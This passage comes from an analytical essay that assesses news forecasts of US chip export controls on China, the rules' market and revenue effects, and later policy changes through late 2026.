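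BIS adopted the aim of the 2021 proposal but used a different method, although the word "capable" appears throughout the list of deposition machines and could lead a hurried reader to think BIS had adopted the proposal itself. Leonard and King deserve credit for identifying the loophole that officials wanted to close, but not for predicting how they would close it.

### Who reported it first

The Wall Street Journal reported the SMIC proposal before Leonard and King did. Reuters' *U.S. considers banning key exports to Chinese chipmaker SMIC* (2021) dates the Journal's story to Thursday, December 9, six days before Fortune ran its copy of Leonard and King's article. According to Tech Wire Asia (2021), the Journal reported that "capable of" would replace "uniquely required", with a limit of 14 nm and smaller, a number that Leonard and King didn't give. Verdict's summary of the same story added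 that the State and Energy departments supported the change.

Leonard and King added the day of the deputies' meeting and a fuller account of what Commerce wanted. The Journal's sources had attributed Commerce's opposition to the harm to American companies, which is accurate but leaves out the alternative Commerce was proposing. Freifeld (2021), in *U.S. still undecided on further restricting China's SMIC*, confirmed that the meeting took place that Thursday. The meeting ended without a decision, and officials raised the possibility of talks with allies, which fits Leonard and King's description of Commerce's position.

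The proposed wording was already a year old by December 2021. Congressman Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio wrote to the commerce secretary on December 21, 2020, asking for a 16 nm threshold and for "capable of producing" in place of "uniquely required". The letter is in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020). The news in December 2021 was that officials were seriously considering the idea. The lawmakers' proposed threshold was closer to the final rule than either newspaper's account was.

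By the summer of 2022, Reuters was well ahead. On July 8, citing five people, it reported that the administration was discussing a ban on tools for Chinese factories making chips at 14 nm and smaller, according to Silicon UK's *US Mulls Fresh Restrictions On China's SMIC*. That was 19 days before Lam Research told investors about its letter, so Reuters had learned something the companies hadn't disclosed. A change of some kind was predictable after July 14, when Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, told Congress he was conducting "a complete review" of chip export policy (Reuters, *Biden administration reviewing China chip export policies, official says*, 2022).

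Reuters was also first to report on memory chips. Alper and Freifeld (2022), in *U.S. considers crackdown on memory chip makers in China*, reported on August 1 that officials were considering limits on tools for advanced NAND factories. Two of their sources said the limits would apply above 128 layers. BIS set the threshold at 128 or more, so the rule also covered factories making chips with exactly 128 layers. The Reuters forecast was still much more precise than "memory chip production".

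The most important advance story came on September 12. Reuters reported, in Inquirer's *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip, tool exports* (2022), that Commerce would publish new regulations the following month based on its letters to KLA, Lam and Applied Materials. Commerce would also codify the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD. One source said the rules could extend to products containing the restricted chips, and they did. Reuters warned that the contents and date might change, but it described the main structure of the rules 25 days before their release and three weeks before Bloomberg's story.

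The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobbying group, had told its members much the same thing the week before, in a notice that Reuters quoted. It expected one or more rules to codify the letters before the November midterm elections. It also expected Commerce to add more Chinese supercomputing organizations to a trade blacklist, but in the main rule BIS instead tightened the terms for 28 that were already blacklisted.

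The New York Times story, by Paul Mozur, Ana Swanson and Edward Wong, came out on October 3, according to Google News. Its main new information was that more Chinese companies and laboratories would face a foreign direct product rule like the one on Huawei, and that Washington would limit chip sales to the most powerful supercomputing projects. It credited Reuters with the earlier news about chips and tools. Leonard and her colleagues credited the Times with reporting the new measures first, so by Bloomberg's own account its story wasn't a scoop. Nakashima and Whalen's Post article has the same date as Bloomberg's, so the dates don't show which was published first.

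Bloomberg's October 3 report added a firm release week and its sources' confirmation of a package that other outlets had reported in pieces. The claim about Nvidia and AMD adds almost nothing to the reporters' record as forecasters, because Nvidia had disclosed its letter in an August 31 filing and Reuters had already reported the plan to codify it. A senior Commerce official had also told Reuters that the department generally tries to turn such letters into regulations.

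Repeated reporting can also be mistaken for confirmation. Le Tollec's note for Sheppard Mullin attributed the news to "reports" and included the phrase "codifying earlier guidance given to specific companies", which matches Bloomberg's sentence word for word. The note is evidence that lawyers were reading the coverage, but not that a law firm had checked it with Commerce. Euronews (2022) and Inquirer both carried the September 12 story, but they count as one source because Reuters did the reporting for both.

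## Judging the reported effects on companies, markets and China

Other outlets reprinted Bloomberg's stories on the rules' release without naming a reporter, so it is unclear whether Leonard worked on them. In its release-day story, reprinted by Caixin as *White House Imposes New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2022), Bloomberg said the rules were aimed at "stopping Beijing's push to develop its own chip industry" and its effort to strengthen its military. Officials described the rules more narrowly. One, quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, told reporters that the controls were for "really high-end advanced chips" and that BIS did not "anticipate a significant commercial impact".

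Like Bloomberg, the research firm Rhodium Group read the policy broadly. An appendix to its *Freeze-in-Place* says one of the policy's objectives was to "freeze in place" China's semiconductor industry. The text of the rules partly supports both this reading and a narrower one. The rules leave most production of older chips alone, but they restrict parts for the chipmaking machines China was developing itself, which goes well beyond keeping a few powerful chips from the military.

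By October 10 Bloomberg was calling the measures the Biden administration's "most aggressive yet", in a story carried by TechCentral, a South African news site. *How Biden's Chip Actions May Be Broadest China Salvo Yet*, an explainer reprinted by BQ Prime, gave the limits for logic and memory factories correctly and mentioned the restriction on US persons, which the October 3 report had missed. But it loosely called the license requirement for AI chips a "ban" and misdated Nvidia's first disclosure to September instead of August 31.

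In the October 10 story, Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that with the Unverified List the US could "pretty much blacklist any company they want in China within two months". Two months is right for a company already on that list, but for any other company BIS's two 60-day periods add up to about four months.

### Reading the share prices

*Chip companies are already slumping* (Carpenter, 2022), a Fortune newsletter, reported that between the close on Thursday, October 6 and midday on Monday, October 10, Nvidia's shares fell 11% and Applied Materials' fell 10%. These falls are weaker evidence of the rules' effect than their size suggests, because chip shares in general also fell. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 6% on Friday and another 3% by midday Monday, or about 9% in total. Nvidia did only about two percentage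 points worse than the index, and Applied Materials about one.

There was a lot of other bad news. AMD cut its revenue forecast after the market closed on Thursday, so a comparison starting from Thursday's close includes the whole reaction to AMD. Samsung and Micron had also recently disappointed investors. On Friday, a strong US jobs report raised fears of higher interest rates, and the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index heavy in technology shares, fell 3.8%. Figures released on Monday showed that worldwide PC shipments had dropped 15% in a year. The chip index had already fallen around 40% since January.

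But subtracting the index can hide some of the harm, because Nvidia and the toolmakers are in it. If the rules hurt the whole industry, part of the damage is in the index's 9% fall. Share prices also respond to new information, and by October 7 investors had known about Nvidia's restrictions since August and about the plan for general rules since Reuters reported it in September. The price falls are therefore weak evidence that the harm was either large or small.

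KLA's shares fell nearly 5% on Monday, the Taipei Times reported. That drop is a slightly clearer measure of the rules' effect because it excludes Friday's trading. KLA earned $2.66 billion in China in the fiscal year that ended in June, nearly 30% of its revenue. An unnamed source said KLA's legal department had told staff in China to stop sales and service to advanced factories there, including plants owned by Intel and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix. A source at another equipment company said, "We are all overreacting at first". Companies that stop sales and service while their lawyers read the rules may resume some of that business later, so the first week's stoppages are a poor guide to lasting losses.

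In Hong Kong, SMIC fell as much as 5.2% on Monday, Hua Hong Semiconductor 10% and Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics 25%. SMIC, the most obvious target, fell the least. It had been on the Entity List since 2020, so its shareholders had probably priced in much of the risk.

### Estimates of lost sales

Rhodium Group estimated that four American equipment makers could lose between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion a year. The fourth company is Teradyne, which makes testing machines. Rhodium multiplied the four companies' $16.2 billion in China sales by the share of China's production capacity in factories that make chips at 22 nm or below. Those factories had 32% of capacity, which gives the high estimate. The Chinese-owned ones among them had 8.8%, which gives the low estimate.

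Rhodium used 22 nm instead of the rules' 16/14 nm because factories at 22 nm would need the restricted transistor design for their next upgrade. The high figure, $5.2 billion, assumes that the US also blocks sales to foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS had promised to review applications for many of those factories case by case, so the figure was close to a worst case under this method.

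The low figure is too low, as Rhodium's second method shows. Chinese-owned advanced factories had 8.8% of capacity but were expected to account for 24% of equipment spending in 2022, because they were expanding and advanced tools cost more. Using spending instead of capacity, Rhodium estimated the loss from Chinese-owned factories alone at $3.1 billion for 2022 and $2.8 billion for 2023, about twice the headline low estimate. Neither method accounts for toolmakers selling the same machines elsewhere, which was realistic because most had order backlogs of more than a year.

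Applied Materials warned on October 12 that the rules would cost it about $400 million in the quarter then ending. Lam Research and KLA gave estimates for 2023 later that month.

| Company | Rhodium, low (per year) | Rhodium, high (per year) | Company's own warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $0.67 billion | $2.41 billion | About $0.4 billion in one quarter |
| Lam Research | $0.48 billion | $1.73 billion | $2.0–2.5 billion in 2023 |
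| KLA | $0.24 billion | $0.85 billion | $0.6–0.9 billion in 2023 |

The impact Lam warned of exceeds even Rhodium's high estimate for the company. Lam sells many machines to memory factories, and the October 7 rules restricted those sales for the first time. Companies also have a reason to estimate high, since investors punish missed forecasts. Still, the official who expected no significant commercial impact was wrong about the toolmakers.

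Readers can't check some of the larger numbers in the coverage. For example, Patel estimated that the restrictions could cut global trade in technology and industry by hundreds of billions of dollars, but Bloomberg printed the estimate without a method or a time period.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for the largest US chipmakers, reacted more mildly than investors did. It said it understood the goal of protecting national security and urged the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and together with other countries.

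### Whether the rules would work

Beijing at first responded only with angry statements. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the measures unfair and said they would harm supply chains and the world's economic recovery. The Global Times, a nationalistic Chinese newspaper, conceded "some short-term difficulties" for the country's chip industry and predicted that the rules would strengthen its determination to become self-reliant. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein warned that China could still retaliate.

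American critics had more practical objections. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the controls to "slow innovation in both China and the U.S." and cost American companies and consumers up to billions of dollars. Companies pay for research out of sales, as Raimondo had argued in 2021, before her department issued the rules. The four toolmakers stood to lose 3% to 10% of their worldwide revenue, according to Rhodium's figures. That would be a significant loss, but hardly enough to stop their research.

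Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, warned that American companies could lose market share if allies kept selling to China. Her objection was stronger for chipmaking machines than for AI chips, because the new foreign direct product rules did not cover most Japanese and Dutch machines. It weakened somewhat in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions.

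The argument that export controls push China toward self-reliance is harder to settle. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Chinese ones, and their money pays for the development of better ones. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* accepted this reasoning for the letters Nvidia and AMD received in August 2022, but argued that the October 7 rules addressed the problem by also restricting chipmaking machines. Without those machines, Chinese chipmakers could be left unable to meet the new demand for their chips.

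Jake Sullivan said in September 2022 that the administration's goal was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2022). Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce official, said China was using its computing power to track its own citizens and modernize its military. In the Bloomberg opinion column *US Chip Restrictions on China*, Culpan (2022) backed the policy but complained about its timing. Analysts interviewed for *U.S. Chip Sanctions "Put Temporary Checkmate on China"* (Patterson, 2022) expected the policy to set Chinese chipmakers back by generations.

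At a trade show in Taipei in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" that had given China's AI developers motivation and government support. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but later events partly support his view. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the country's market by August 2026.

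Sullivan's policy may still have achieved its aim of protecting the American lead, because Chinese chips can take over the Chinese market while remaining well behind the best American ones. Beijing also decides case by case which Nvidia chips may enter, so American controls are only part of the reason Chinese companies buy Chinese chips.

### Leonard's later chip stories

Fortune lists Leonard's byline on five later Bloomberg stories that follow the same dispute, four of them written with MacKenzie Hawkins.

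In July 2023 Leonard and King reported that chief executives of chip companies were going to Washington to fight restrictions on sales to China. The administration tightened the rules anyway that October, closing the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800.

Leonard's co-written story of September 2, 2024 reported that China was threatening to retaliate if Japan restricted more chip exports, and that Toyota feared getting caught up in it. Three months later the US expanded its own rules and exempted Japan and the Netherlands from some of the new equipment controls, after months of negotiations, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. The December package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and it added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to GZERO Media. China retaliated with its own restrictions the next day, after an American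 decision rather than the Japanese one discussed in Leonard's story.

On January 9, 2025, Hawkins and Leonard reported that Biden would further limit exports of Nvidia's AI chips before leaving office. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule that month, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The story was a very good forecast, but it was soon out of date as a guide to what companies would have to do, because the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

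In February 2025 Leonard, Hawkins and Cagan Koc reported that Trump's team was seeking to toughen Biden's chip controls on China. In April the administration halted exports of AI chips to China, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the US limits. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed its decision on the H20 three months later. It then began to approve sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

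Reports on the H200 are easy to misread because an approved license does not mean the chips were delivered. Records released by a House committee show licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries the following month. Each company's American licenses allow it up to 100,000 chips, according to James, but most of them must stay outside the mainland.

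The last of the five stories, from May 2025, reported that the US was considering letting the United Arab Emirates buy more than a million of Nvidia's leading chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. This confirmed that the US was willing to allow such sales, but the number authorized was a small fraction of the one in the story's headline.

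### The controls in late 2026

The latest change is an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting, in other countries, the computing power they can't import. It describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In 2022 the council pushed for the controls and Commerce wrote them, so a reporter who now relies on sources at Commerce could miss the start of the next rule.

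The press release leaves out a large part of the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now also need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. Sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report them.

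The restriction on remote access applies worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with computing above a limit of 12 million, using the same kind of measure as the October 7 rules. About 2,400 A100 chips would reach that limit. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

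The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after BIS announced it would not enforce the earlier rule. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. On the day the new rule took effect, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, with Vladimir Putin present, and reached no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).
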